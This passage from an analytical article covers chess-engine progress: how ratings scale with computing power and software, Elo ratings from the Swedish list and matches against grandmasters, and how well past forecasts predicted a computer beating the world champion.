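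Part of the later decline comes from draws, which rose from 16% of Houdini's games at the first doubling to 64% at the twelfth, from 4 to 8 million nodes. Adam Hair, in *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, found with another program that the gains shrink much less if draws are left out. Houdini's gain also falls less without draws, from 416 Elo points to 247, than with them, from 303 to 78. The faster version still wins most of the decisive games, but draws count in real matches, so a forecast of match results should include them.

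### Old programs on new computers

A modern program's advantage on an old computer measures only part of software progress, because its programmers designed it for faster machines. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano distinguished software that is better at any speed from software that is better only with more computing power. He offered up to $10,000 for an experiment to separate the two. The experiment would measure how little computing power a new program needs to match an old program running on old hardware, and how much the old program needs to match the new one running on modern hardware. If the new program needs a hundredth of the old computer's power, but the old program needs 10,000 times the modern computer's power, much of the progress is adaptation to faster machines.

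Hippke had already done a version of the test on old hardware, and tried the reverse in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 games it played against a current Stockfish on a modern computer. Losing every game shows that the gap is large, but not how large, so Hippke compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much computing power to match the newer one, but processors of similar price had become only eight times faster in those years. Running Stockfish 3 eight times faster gained it 189 points, between 30% and 50% of the gap, and better software accounted for the rest. Hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less.

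The range is wide because the two versions' ratings differ by 631 points when Stockfish plays itself, but by only 379 on the CCRL list, where they face many programs. This is direct evidence that self-play exaggerates rating differences, at least between versions of one program. If it exaggerated Houdini's gains by the same proportion, and the top rating of 3200 were correct, Houdini would reach 2850 at about 115,000 nodes instead of 370,000. That correction is slightly larger than the straight line's error, so the worked forecast is a poor guide to how many nodes Houdini needs to match a human champion, though it still shows well how a bending curve misleads a forecaster.

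More recent tests on the *Useful data* page show adaptation to greater computing power. In games with ten seconds per side plus a tenth of a second per move, Stockfish 14 needs about six times as long to match Stockfish 17. For games six times longer, the page lists a factor of 16. The matches stop at eight times the thinking time, where Stockfish 14 was still behind, so the 16 seems to be an extrapolation. Either way, the newer program's advantage, measured in computing power, grows as both programs get more time.

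Adaptation may also explain why Thompson, Ge and Manso could fit a straight line to the ratings of 31 programs even though each program's own curve bends. By the time computers were fast enough to put an old program on the flatter part of its curve, programmers had written new ones that made better use of the extra speed. A forecaster who extends a line through successive programs is therefore assuming that software will keep improving along with hardware.

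### Programs with neural networks

Newer versions of Stockfish evaluate positions with a small neural network. Meloni (2021), in *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, ran more than 110,000 games with Stockfish 13 and other programs at limits from 1 to 256 million nodes per move. Meloni linked the results to human ratings through an older program, Fruit, rated 2830 on a Swedish list calibrated with games against people. Stockfish 13 needed fewer than 100,000 nodes to beat Fruit. At high limits, Stockfish 13 played as well with the network as it did with its older evaluation function and sixteen times as many nodes, though each node took about twice as long with the network. Below about 700 nodes, the network gave no advantage.

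John Kominek repeated the comparison with Stockfish 15 in *The Stockfish ELO problem* (2022). The network again reached each rating with far fewer nodes than the older evaluation, which had almost caught up at 256 million nodes. The new software would have passed human level sooner, without much changing the rating at which the curve flattens.

Leela Chess Zero combines a larger network, trained on games against itself, with Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programs made popular. In Meloni's tests it played above 2200 when it examined one node per move, and at about 3000 when it examined 100. Its node counts are not comparable with Stockfish's, because it examines nodes about a thousand times more slowly. Hippke estimated that Leela would need about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach 3000 on a 1990s computer, and would do relatively worse on slower ones. Some old machines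 could not hold the network. These estimates leave out training, which takes far more computing power than playing, so a 1990s programmer might not have been able to train such a network even with the right method.

The bend also appears in recent network programs. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained one in two and a half days on eight graphics chips and tested it with different amounts of search. Going from 100 searched positions per move to 1,000 added 469 points, the next tenfold increase added 189, and the next 137, so the gain per doubling fell from 141 points to 41. Alsakka saw no flattening between 800 and 12,800 positions, but each of those ratings could be wrong by 76 points or more, so a decline as large as Braun's would not have shown up. At much higher search limits, Cscuile (2018), in *400,000 Nodes Per Move Scaling*, reported that Leela gained only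 1 to 7 points per doubling.

Blass (2026) writes in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* that the best chess programs now gain almost nothing from doubled speed, compared with about 70 Elo points in the past. Draws are a large part of the reason. Kominek estimated from rating-list games between Stockfish 15 and other leading programs in 2022 that equal opponents would draw 94% of their games on one processor core and 97% on four.

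## Chess ratings and matches from 1957 to today

The experiments described so far varied either computing power or software and held the other fixed. In the history of computer chess, both improved together, and builders also chose how much to spend on their machines. Rating lists, which are based on games between programs, and matches against people both show the combined result. The lists contain far more games, but only the matches show directly when machines began to beat the best human players.

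### Forty years of the Swedish rating list

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) tested chess computers and programs against each other from 1984 to 2023. Each side had two hours for its first 40 moves and another hour for every 20 after that, according to Sandin, who chaired the association, and Haworth. PC programs played on two separate, connected computers, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Engine Rating Lists*. In 2000 the association used games against people to calibrate its ratings. The table shows the top-rated program at the end of selected years.

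| Year | Leading program | Test computer | Rating | Points gained per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 4 MHz 6502 | 1631 | – |
| 1990 | Mephisto Portorose | 36 MHz 68030 | 2138 | 85 |
| 1996 | Rebel 8.0 | 90 MHz Pentium | 2337 | 33 |
| 2001 | Chess Tiger 14.0 | 1200 MHz Athlon | 2709 | 74 |
| 2007 | Rybka 2.3.1 | 1200 MHz Athlon | 2935 | 38 |
| 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | 2.4 GHz Q6600, four cores | 3238 | 303 |
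| 2016 | Komodo 9.1 | 2.4 GHz Q6600, four cores | 3366 | 16 |
| 2017 | Komodo 11.01 | 3.6 GHz Ryzen, eight cores | 3406 | 40 |
| 2021 | Stockfish 13 | 3.6 GHz Ryzen, eight cores | 3578 | 43 |
| 2023 | Leela Chess Zero 0.29 | RTX 3060 Ti graphics card | 3586 | 4 |

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* compared the rating list with a straight-line trend and found no jump between 1984 and 2018 as large as ten years of progress. The top rating rose by an average of 55 points a year over that period, so a jump of that size would have put a program about 550 points above the trend.

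Much of the unevenness arose because the association kept the same test computers for years and then replaced them. In 1999 and 2001, when the leading program ran on a much faster computer than the year before, the top rating rose by 134 and 102 points. From 2001 to 2007, every leading program ran on the same 1200 MHz Athlon, and the top rating still rose by 226 points. Unless the rating scale drifted, all of that gain came from better software.

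### The jump of 2008

In 2008 Deep Rybka 3 topped the list with a rating 303 points above the previous year's leader. The top rating had risen by 57 points a year until then, so the jump equalled more than five years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts measures the discontinuity as four years, the largest in the record.

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, traced the jump to two changes that happened at about the same time. The new version of Rybka was much stronger than the old one, and the association had just replaced its test computers with ones that had twice the clock speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. Two other rating lists, CCRL and CEGT, also recorded large jumps at about that time without changing hardware, so much of the gain came from Rybka itself. The Swedish jump was roughly 120 points larger than theirs, and the average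 program on the Swedish list gained about the same amount from the new computers. That leaves about 180 points for the new software, or about three years of progress at the earlier rate.

The 120 points from hardware appeared on the list all at once in 2008 because the association had been testing on the same computer model since 2001. Chess players had been buying faster computers throughout those years, so the 2007 list understated how well a new home computer could play.

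The top rating then hardly moved for five years. Grace, writing in 2013, described decades of steady progress, one large jump and no progress since. By 2018 the top rating had risen another 261 points. Extending the 1984–2007 trend would have given a forecast 246 points too low for 2008, 3 points too low for 2012 and 57 points too high for 2018. The jump brought forward the progress of the next few years without changing the long-run pace. After 2018 the top rating fell well behind the trend, and by 2023 it was 256 points below it.

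### How much of the progress came from hardware

Grace estimated that chess programs gained around 50 points a year over four decades and that faster hardware was responsible for about half of this, though she described the estimates of the hardware share as very noisy. Thompson and colleagues gave hardware a much larger role. In their regression, computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings. They attributed the remaining 12% to all other factors, including software improvements that did not depend on faster computers.

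That split attributes very little of the gain to software. The computing power that chess programs used grew by 38% a year, or 0.14 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. At the estimated 242 points for each tenfold increase, that growth would account for 34 of the 37.6 points gained in an average year. Yet the Swedish list rose by 38 points a year from 2001 to 2007 on a single type of computer.

The conflict arises because the regression gives hardware the credit for any software progress that happened at the same time. Suppose a program's rating R depends on its computing power C and the year t of its release:

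R = a + h·log₁₀C + s·t

Here h is the number of points that a tenfold increase in computing power adds to a given program, and s is the number that better software adds each year. If computing power also grows at a steady rate, so that log₁₀C = c + g·t, then t can be replaced by (log₁₀C − c)/g. The equation becomes

R = constant + (h + s/g)·log₁₀C

A regression of ratings on computing power therefore measures h + s/g, not h and s separately. With g at 0.14, a slope of 242 is equally consistent with hardware adding 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power and software adding nothing, with hardware adding 121 points and software adding 17 a year, or with hardware adding nothing and software adding 34 a year. The share of variation in ratings that the regression attributes to computing power is the same in all three cases.

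Computing power did not grow perfectly steadily, so Thompson and colleagues could test, in an appendix, whether changes in computing power from one observation to the next went with changes in rating. The estimated gain from a tenfold increase in computing power fell from 242 rating points to 93, and computing power explained only 3% of the variation. The standard error was 55, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 200. They note that this is a demanding test, because programmers may need time to take advantage of a faster computer.

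Thompson and colleagues defend their claim that computing power caused the improvement in chess by citing experiments in which more of it improved results. The self-play matches show that faster machines play better chess, but not how much of the historical gain came from speed. Their measure of computing power in chess is also a problem, because the number of positions a program examines per second depends on efficient programming as well as on the processor. They partly concede the general point in their conclusion, crediting computing power together with the changes in algorithms needed to harness it.

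An older argument made the same mistake without a regression. As Grace recounts, David Levy and Monroe Newborn observed in 1991 that the best programs had gained about 200 rating points for each extra ply that faster hardware made possible between 1978 and 1989. This matched Ken Thompson's experiments with Belle, so they took it as confirmation that a ply was worth 200 points. Grace objected that hardware could account for the whole gain only if software had barely improved in those eleven years, which seemed implausible.

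Separating the effects of hardware and software requires comparing the same program on different computers, or different programs on the same one. Ordinary rating lists contain few such pairs. Hippke searched the CCRL blitz list for an old program on modern hardware and found none, so the comparison in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* needed new games. In that test, which covered software from 2013 to 2021, hardware accounted for 30% to 50% of the improvement. In Grace's comparison for an earlier period, Rybka 4.1 was about 200 points stronger than Rybka 1.1, from 2006, on equivalent hardware.

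*SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31* (Sandin, 2023), the final Swedish list, rates five programs on both the four-core computer of 2008 and the eight-core computer that replaced it. They rated 28 to 79 points higher on the newer machine, with an average gain of 54. The top rating rose by 340 points between 2008 and 2021, so on this list better software contributed about 84% of the gain. Each individual rating could be wrong by 30 points or more, but even if hardware contributed twice as much, software would still account for about two thirds of the gain.

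These shares differ partly because the hardware improved by different amounts. Hippke's comparison allowed for processors eight times faster, while the Swedish association moved to a machine with twice the cores and one and a half times the clock speed. No single hardware share applies to the whole history of chess, but Grace's estimate of roughly half is a reasonable middle figure.

The split between hardware and software matters to a forecaster only if one of them starts improving at a different rate, because the combined trend already includes both at their old rates. If half of the regression's slope comes from software, a company with a hundred times its rivals' computing power but no better software would lead them by 242 points, not the 484 that the full slope predicts. The Deep Blue team assumed 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed when deciding how large a machine to build.

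### Matches against the best players

In 1967 MacHack became the first program to play in a tournament, finishing with one draw and four losses. The following year David Levy, an international master, bet that no computer would beat him in a match by 1978. He won the bet in 1978 by defeating Chess 4.7, but the program took one game, the first a computer had won against a master. In 1981 Cray Blitz became the first program to achieve a master rating, and Belle followed soon after (Regan 2017, *Chess and Informatics*). In 1988 Hitech beat the grandmaster Arnold Denker in a match, and Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, a former candidate for the world championship, in a tournament game (Regan 2017).

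These steps fit a steady rise. If the best machines had a rating of 800 in 1957, 2200 in 1981, 2500 in 1988 and Kasparov's 2850 in 1997, they gained 58 points a year in the first period, 43 in the second and 39 in the third. The 1957 figure is a guess, and so is the 1988 figure, because beating two grandmasters does not establish a grandmaster's rating.

The table lists the main matches from Levy's onwards. The last column converts each score into the machine's rating lead.

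| Year | Human player | Machine | Machine's score | Machine's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | David Levy, international master | Chess 4.7 | 1½–4½ | −191 |
| 1996 | Garry Kasparov, world champion | Deep Blue | 2–4 | −120 |
| 1997 | Garry Kasparov, world champion | Deep Blue | 3½–2½ | 58 |
| 2002 | Vladimir Kramnik, world champion | Deep Fritz | 4–4 | 0 |
| 2003 | Garry Kasparov, highest-rated player | Deep Junior | 3–3 | 0 |
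| 2003 | Garry Kasparov, highest-rated player | X3D Fritz | 2–2 | 0 |
| 2005 | Michael Adams, among the world's top ten | Hydra | 5½–½ | 417 |
| 2006 | Vladimir Kramnik, world champion | Deep Fritz | 4–2 | 120 |

No single match in this section is long enough to establish when machines went from losing to the best players to beating them reliably. In 1997, Deep Blue won two games against Kasparov, lost one and drew three. With Haworth's correction for draws, its true strength during the match could have been anywhere from about 140 rating points below Kasparov's to 310 above. IBM had heavily upgraded the machine since its 1996 loss to Kasparov, so the two matches can't be pooled, and there are no later games to add because Deep Blue never played in public again.

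The drawn matches of 2002 and 2003 are more informative as a group. Three commercial programs scored nine points in 18 games against the world's two strongest players. With so few games, the two sides' true ratings could have differed by about 110 points in either direction, so the programs were close to the champions' level five and six years after Deep Blue's victory. The Swedish list supports this conclusion. Its leaders were rated 2759 in 2002 and 2791 in 2003, slightly below Kasparov, and the match computers were faster than the association's.

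Hydra, a machine with custom chess hardware, then scored 5.5 out of 6 against Adams. Kramnik lost by a smaller margin in 2006, and in one of his two losses he overlooked a checkmate in one move. That was the last major match in which a reigning champion played a leading program on equal terms.

### 1997 or 2006

People usually say computers passed human level at chess in 1997 because Deep Blue that year became the first machine to beat a reigning champion in a match at tournament speed. But winning a short match by one point doesn't show that Deep Blue would have had the higher rating over many games. AI Impacts therefore dates superhuman chess to 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish list. That was above the highest human rating up to then, Kasparov's 2851, and above Carlsen's later record of 2882.

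The two dates also refer to very different computers. Deep Blue was a single supercomputer that examined 200 million positions per second, while the Swedish association tested commercial programs on ordinary PCs. The top program on its list at the end of 1997, Hiarcs 6.0, ran on a 200 MHz Pentium and was rated 2418. Nine years later, Rybka was rated 484 points higher, a gain of 54 points a year, which is the list's normal pace. IBM's spending therefore brought the victory forward by nearly a decade compared with home computers. Better software could have done the same, since Hippke estimates that a 2016 program would have matched Kasparov on a mid-1990s PC.

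If Deep Blue was as strong as Kasparov, it was about 430 points above the best program on the Swedish list, or eight years ahead of the trend. That lead is below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold but twice the size of the 2008 jump. AI Impacts' analysis omits it because the association never tested Deep Blue. How smooth a record looks depends partly on which machines it includes, and a list limited to consumer hardware leaves out the best-funded projects.

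The 2006 date is also uncertain, because the Swedish ratings had rested mostly on games between computers since the calibration of 2000. The programs would have passed Kasparov's rating in 2008 if the list overstated their strength by 100 points, or in 2005 if it understated their strength by 50. Kramnik's defeat makes a much later date unlikely.

Programs took about ten years to overtake the world champion, from Deep Blue's defeat in 1996 to Kramnik's in 2006. A program gaining 54 rating points a year would take a little over seven years to go from 200 points below the champion to 200 above, so the matches fit a steady rise in strength and would be hard to reconcile with a sudden one.

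### About 49 years from beginner to champion

AI Impacts estimates that machines took about 49 years to cross the human range in chess, from a beginner's rating of around 800 in 1957 to Rybka's 2902 in 2006. The figure is 40 years if Deep Blue is the end point.

The 1957 rating is less certain than the final one. It comes from a graph that the roboticist Hans Moravec published in 1999 without a source. The program was probably Alex Bernstein's, the first to play a complete game on a computer. Another unsourced chart, by L. Stephen Coles, shows a machine rated above 1000 around 1950, when no computer could yet play a full game. AI Impacts preferred Moravec's figure and concluded that machines probably reached beginner level almost as soon as they could play. An error of 200 points in the 1957 rating would change the average pace over the 49 years by only 4 points a year, from 43 to 39 or 47.

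Machines gained rating points more slowly between master and champion level than between beginner and master. They took 24 years to gain the 1,400 points from beginner to master, and another 25 to gain the last 700 on the Swedish list. Cray Blitz reached master level in 1981. A supercomputer beat the champion 16 years after that, and it took about 25 years for a home computer to become stronger than the champion.

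### Ratings since 2006

Machines have been above the human range for 20 years and have continued to improve, but ratings have become a poor measure of how much. On the final Swedish list, at the end of 2023, the top eight programs were within 18 points of each other, and most of their ratings were uncertain by 25 to 50 points. Stockfish 16 played 40-game matches against Leela Chess Zero and Dragon, and both matches ended 20–20.

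Different lists now give the same program very different ratings. *CEGT* rated Stockfish 18 at 3612 in February 2026 (Schüle, 2026). *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* rated it at 4093 on one list and 3829 on another (Banks, 2026). These two lists use different sets of shuffled starting positions, and a program called Reckless was slightly ahead of Stockfish 18 on the first. Pohl's list of 5 December rated Stockfish 18 at 3875 (Pohl, 2026). Pohl calls the unit "Celo", for "computer Elo", because he thinks engine ratings no longer have any realistic connection with the human scale.

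Within one list the differences still mean something, but draws compress them. If the stronger of two programs never loses and draws a share d of its games, its score is 1 − d/2, and its rating lead is

400·log₁₀((2 − d)/d)

Draws limit how large a rating lead can get. A program that never loses leads by 191 points if half the games are drawn, 35 if 90% are drawn, and only 10 if 97% are drawn. The Stockfish project measured a lead of only 36 points for Stockfish 15, released in 2022, over Stockfish 14. But when the two versions played each opening twice, once with each colour, Stockfish 15 won nine times as many of these pairs as it lost. If only the decided pairs counted, that ratio would correspond to a lead of 382 points.

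Testers have dealt with draws in two ways. Ed Schröder left them out of a rating list in the discussion *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, where Stockfish 13 had won 1,157 of its 1,203 decisive games. Pohl starts games from openings that already favour White, but 63% of his 39,000 games with Stockfish 19 still ended in draws. White won all but 41 of the rest. On this test Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, is 94 points ahead of Stockfish 16, released in June 2023. That gain of 29 points a year would be much harder to see with balanced openings.

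Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, argues that chess ratings have an upper limit because a strong enough program can always draw. The argument supports a limit but not a particular number. Friedel estimates the limit at around 4000 for normal chess, but Banks published a rating list two weeks later for games from shuffled starting positions, and it has 16 programs above 4000. The limit depends on the openings, the opponents and the list's baseline rating.

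### Giving grandmasters an extra piece

Chess programs can still be compared with people in games at odds, where the program starts without one of its pieces. Over three matches with grandmasters, the program Komodo Dragon won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 while starting without a knight. That was the best result at such odds and at fairly slow speeds until the Leela Chess Zero project trained a network for them. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that the new version won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes plus ten seconds a move for each side.

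At the end of 2024 the project found a stronger opponent, Awonder Liang. His rating of 2687 was the highest of anyone on record to accept knight odds from a program, according to the discussion *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*. Liang won one game, drew seven and lost six. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) records that all six losses came in the ten games with three minutes a side plus two seconds a move. The project concluded that even strong players needed more time to compete.

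Joel Benjamin, another grandmaster, then played eight games at the slow speed of classical tournaments in January 2025. In *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, Blass (2025) quotes Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster and chess programmer, who reported that Benjamin led 4–3 with one game to play. With enough time, then, an extra knight made a grandmaster roughly equal to the program, whereas it would normally decide a game between two grandmasters.

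At faster speeds the handicap has to be larger. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, lost a blitz match 14 to 2 with an extra knight. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura then lost another 9½ to 4½ with an extra rook, even though he moved first in eight of the 14 games. With an extra queen and even less time, he drew a match.

These results are hard to convert into rating points. A program that starts a knight down has a losing position, so it can win only if the human makes mistakes. An ordinary program chooses moves as if its opponent will play well, and may trade pieces into a hopeless ending. The specialised networks avoid this, so part of the improvement since Komodo Dragon comes from training for odds games and not from better chess in general.

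The handicaps have nevertheless grown. In November 2025, 19 strong players at a club in Jerusalem played Leela at a classical time control of 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, and most of them started a rook ahead. A similar earlier event, against Komodo, had used knight odds. After the games, Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) questioned whether an extra rook still guarantees that a master will win. In March 2026 the project offered a $300 prize for blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight. Under the rules in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), a titled player with an online blitz rating above 2500 had to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games to win the prize.

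## Forecasts of when a computer would beat the world chess champion

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it. They based this on recent developments and the speed of research (passage reprinted in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*). Deep Blue beat the world champion 29 years after that deadline. Simon later said he had been off by a factor of four (*A Prediction Ahead of its Time*).

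Other people kept forecasting the same event for almost four decades, using very different methods. The obvious date for scoring their forecasts is 1997, but 2006 is fairer to those who meant a computer clearly stronger than the champion.

### Bets and hunches

At a party in Edinburgh in 1968, John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, lost a chess game to David Levy, then the Scottish champion, and told Levy that a program would beat him within ten years. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), Levy recalls thinking this was nonsense and offering to bet £500, more than half his annual salary, that it wouldn't happen. Donald Michie, who ran Edinburgh's machine intelligence department, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet. The AI researcher Seymour Papert wanted to bet on five years, but Levy thought that would be unfair to Papert and held him to ten. The stakes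 eventually reached £1,250.

Levy won the bet in 1978, and then won $1,000 from the computer scientist Dan McCracken by staying unbeaten for another five years. In 1989 he lost 4–0 to Deep Thought, the score he had predicted. McCarthy had expected a computer to beat Levy within ten years, but it took 21. He had also expected an intelligent program to win the bet for him, and was sorry that the progress had come from brute-force search.

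It is easier to bet that something won't happen within ten years than to name the year when it will, and Levy's longer-range guesses were poor. In the early 1970s he speculated that no program would become an international master before 2000, and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. By 1979 he was sure that a computer would eventually become world champion (Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*). By 1990 Deep Thought had scored 86% in 14 games against international masters.

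Stronger players' forecasts were no more accurate. When a journalist asked Kasparov in January 1988 whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, he said "No way." Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later. Asked in 1989 whether a computer would ever be world champion, Kasparov called the idea ridiculous (*Chess and Computers*).

### Fitting a line

In 1978 Gillogly began plotting the strength of chess programs against the power of their computers, on a logarithmic scale. The same year, Monroe Newborn independently began plotting programs' tournament results against the number of positions they examined in three minutes, the average time for a move. He suggested that each doubling of speed added 100 rating points. Curves like these let a forecaster estimate how fast a champion-level machine must be, but not when someone will build it. Heinz recounts that Levy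 later plotted the best tournament performances against the year, which gives a date directly.

In *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?*, Levy (1986) fitted a straight line to the best results that programs had achieved against people. Levy has since said that the line predicted a first match win over the world champion in 1997. But four years before the 1997 match, Whitley (1993) wrote in *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* that the line, based on ratings from 1967 to 1985, reached champion level in 1994. Whitley was describing a 1991 book by Levy and Newborn.

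Both dates could be right if Levy allowed a few years between a computer reaching the champion's level and winning a match. A change of rating scale could also explain the gap, since Levy put American ratings about 150 points above international ones, a difference of three years' progress at 50 points a year. Whitley's version is less open to hindsight because nobody yet knew the answer. Depending on which date is used, Levy's error was either zero or three years.

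The method gives a similar answer with much cruder data. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) mentions three milestones: one program reached a rating of about 1500, the level of an average tournament player, in 1966; another passed 2000 in 1979; and Belle passed 2200 in 1983. The best-fitting line through these milestones rises by about 40 points a year and reaches Kasparov's 2850 in 1999. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), the inventor Ray Kurzweil used a gain of about 45 points a year and arrived at 1998.

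### Forecasting from search speed

Ken Thompson later recalled rough calculations from the early 1980s suggesting that a world-class machine would need to search around 12 or 13 plies. Belle searched about eight, so it needed four or five more. If each extra ply takes 5.5 times the work, that means 900 to 5,000 times Belle's speed. The usual figure for Belle is 160,000 positions per second, which gives a target of roughly 150 to 800 million positions per second. Deep Blue examined 200 million per second, which is within that range.

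Thompson was less accurate about the date. In November 1981 he expected a computer champion in 25 to 30 years (between 2006 and 2011), according to mclure (1981), in *John McCarthy and computer chess*. He also thought brute force might have reached its limit. If speed had doubled every two years, computers would have reached his target of 12 or 13 plies between 2001 and 2006.

The Deep Thought team made the opposite error. In their 1990 article, Hsu and colleagues planned a successor that would examine a billion positions per second, over 1,000 times as many as Deep Thought. They expected the extra speed to add 800 rating points, bringing the machine to 3400, about 500 above Kasparov's record rating on their scale. With other improvements, they thought it might beat him "perhaps as soon as 1992". Their figures imply a gain of 267 points for each tenfold increase in speed, compared with the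 200 that the Deep Blue team reportedly assumed in its planning.

The machine that won in 1997 came five years later than that and had a fifth of the planned speed. The article's rule would have given a machine of that speed a rating of about 3250, which was 350 points above Kasparov's. Deep Blue's one-point victory suggests that the two were much closer. If they were equal, each tenfold increase in speed from Deep Thought to Deep Blue came with a gain of only about 125 points, even though the team had also added much chess knowledge. The plan succeeded because it included a margin of 500 points.

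### Experts' estimates from 1989 to 1993

At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, 43 computer scientists and strong players gave a year in which a computer would defeat the world champion. The median was about 2000, and the mean, excluding those who answered "never", was 2005. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Thought's chips, said 1994, and Robert Hyatt said 2000. Levy said 2014, although his own line had pointed to the 1990s. Earlier that year Hans Berliner, whose program Hitech had just beaten a grandmaster, had predicted success within a few years. The newspaper report *‘Deep Thought’ in chess* gives his forecast as three years, and Keene's *Computer slayer* (1989) gives it as four.

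Some experts became more pessimistic as the event approached. In March 1993 Hyatt moved his estimate to between 2010 and 2020. He had spent years on the problem of how to evaluate an isolated passed pawn, which wins some games and loses others. A human could usually tell which, but his program could not search deep enough to find out. Hyatt thought that general rules of this kind would let programs beat masters but not Kasparov.

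Jonathan Schaeffer gave a similar reason at a 1991 conference panel, published as Levinson, Hsu and colleagues (1991), *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence*. He expected conventional methods to fall short of the champion "for a long time to come", because it was easy to set up positions that a program would misunderstand even if it ran 1,000 times as fast. Marsland, on the same panel, predicted from expected advances in computer technology that the champion would lose an informal game to a computer within ten years and a 12-game match within 25.

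Hyatt and Schaeffer were right about the programs' weaknesses, but they wrongly assumed that most of them had to be fixed before a machine could win a match. The table compares the forecasts with both possible dates.

| Made | Forecaster | Method | Predicted date | Error against 1997 | Error against 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Simon and Newell | judgement | by 1968 | 29 years early | 38 early |
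| 1981 | Ken Thompson | judgement, after experiments with Belle | 2006–2011 | 9–14 late | 0–5 late |
| 1986 | Levy | line through ratings by year | 1994 or 1997 | 3 early or exact | 12 or 9 early |
| 1989 | Berliner | judgement | 1992–1993 | 4–5 early | 13–14 early |
| 1989 | 43 experts (median) | survey | about 2000 | 3 late | 6 early |
| 1989 | Levy | survey answer | 2014 | 17 late | 8 late |
| 1990 | Hsu and colleagues | planned speed and points per tenfold | 1992 | 5 early | 14 early |
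| 1990 | Kurzweil | ratings gained per year | 1998 | 1 late | 8 early |
| 1991 | Marsland | expected hardware | by 2016 | up to 19 late | up to 10 late |
| 1993 | Hyatt | missing chess knowledge | 2010–2020 | 13–23 late | 4–14 late |

How accurate the forecasts look depends on which date counts as the computer's victory. Thompson's range misses Deep Blue's 1997 win by at least nine years but includes 2006, and the survey's mean of 2005 is only a year off. The survey question did not specify whether the computer had to win a single game or a match. Hyatt, who had answered it, understood it to mean a match for the title.

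### From Belle to Deep Blue

Suppose a forecaster in 1983 knew that a machine would one day examine 200 million positions per second, and wanted to predict its rating. The starting point is Belle, at 160,000 positions per second. It had just passed 2200, and Thompson later put it at about 2300, so 2250 is a reasonable figure. Deep Blue was 1,250 times faster, which is 3.1 factors of ten or 10.3 doublings. At 200 points per tenfold increase,

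2250 + 200 × log₁₀(1,250) = 2250 + 619 = 2869,

which is almost exactly Kasparov's level. The table repeats the calculation with the 1990 article's slope, with the 242 points that Thompson, Ge and Manso later estimated, and with Newborn's 100 points per doubling. It also shows the speed needed to reach 2850, and the year when a machine would reach that speed if speeds doubled every two years or every 16 months. The shorter interval is the actual average from Belle in 1983 to Deep Blue in 1997.

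| Assumed gain | Predicted rating of Deep Blue | Positions per second needed for 2850 | Year, doubling every two years | Year, doubling every 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 per tenfold | 2870 | 160 million | 2003 | 1996 |
| 242 per tenfold | 3000 | 48 million | 1999 | 1994 |
| 267 per tenfold | 3080 | 28 million | 1998 | 1993 |
| 100 per doubling | 3280 | 10 million | 1995 | 1991 |

If speed doubles every two years, the choice of how many rating points to assume per tenfold increase in speed moves the forecast by eight years. The assumed growth rate of speed matters about as much. At 200 points per tenfold increase, the forecast is 2003 with the slower growth rate and 1996 with the faster one. A forecaster who extrapolated from ordinary computers would have underestimated how quickly chess machines were gaining speed from custom chips and parallel processing.

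The result of the 1997 match rules out only the steepest of the four slopes. Deep Blue's strength could have been anywhere from about 2710 to 3160, and the first three predictions fall within that range. The starting rating is also a problem, because Belle's rating was on the American scale and Kasparov's 2850 was on the international one. Raising the target by 100 points to allow for this would move the dates in the two-year column two to three years later.

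The close match at 200 points per tenfold increase is also partly a coincidence. Deep Thought, at 750,000 positions per second, was less than five times as fast as Belle. The rule predicts a rating of about 2380 for it, but its results against human players were above 2600. Deep Thought searched more selectively than Belle, looking further ahead wherever a player had only one good reply. Better software therefore produced much of the early gain, and the later gain from speed was smaller than the rule predicts, so the two errors nearly cancel by 1997.

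### Skill or luck

In HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, Levy called most of his public predictions "spot on" but admitted that his forecast for Go had failed. His record in chess was also mixed. He won his two bets and his line was accurate, but his science-fiction remark and his 2014 survey answer were badly wrong. He also did not expect Deep Blue to win in 1997. He told the Computer History Museum that years of hearing others predict progress too early had made him doubt it.

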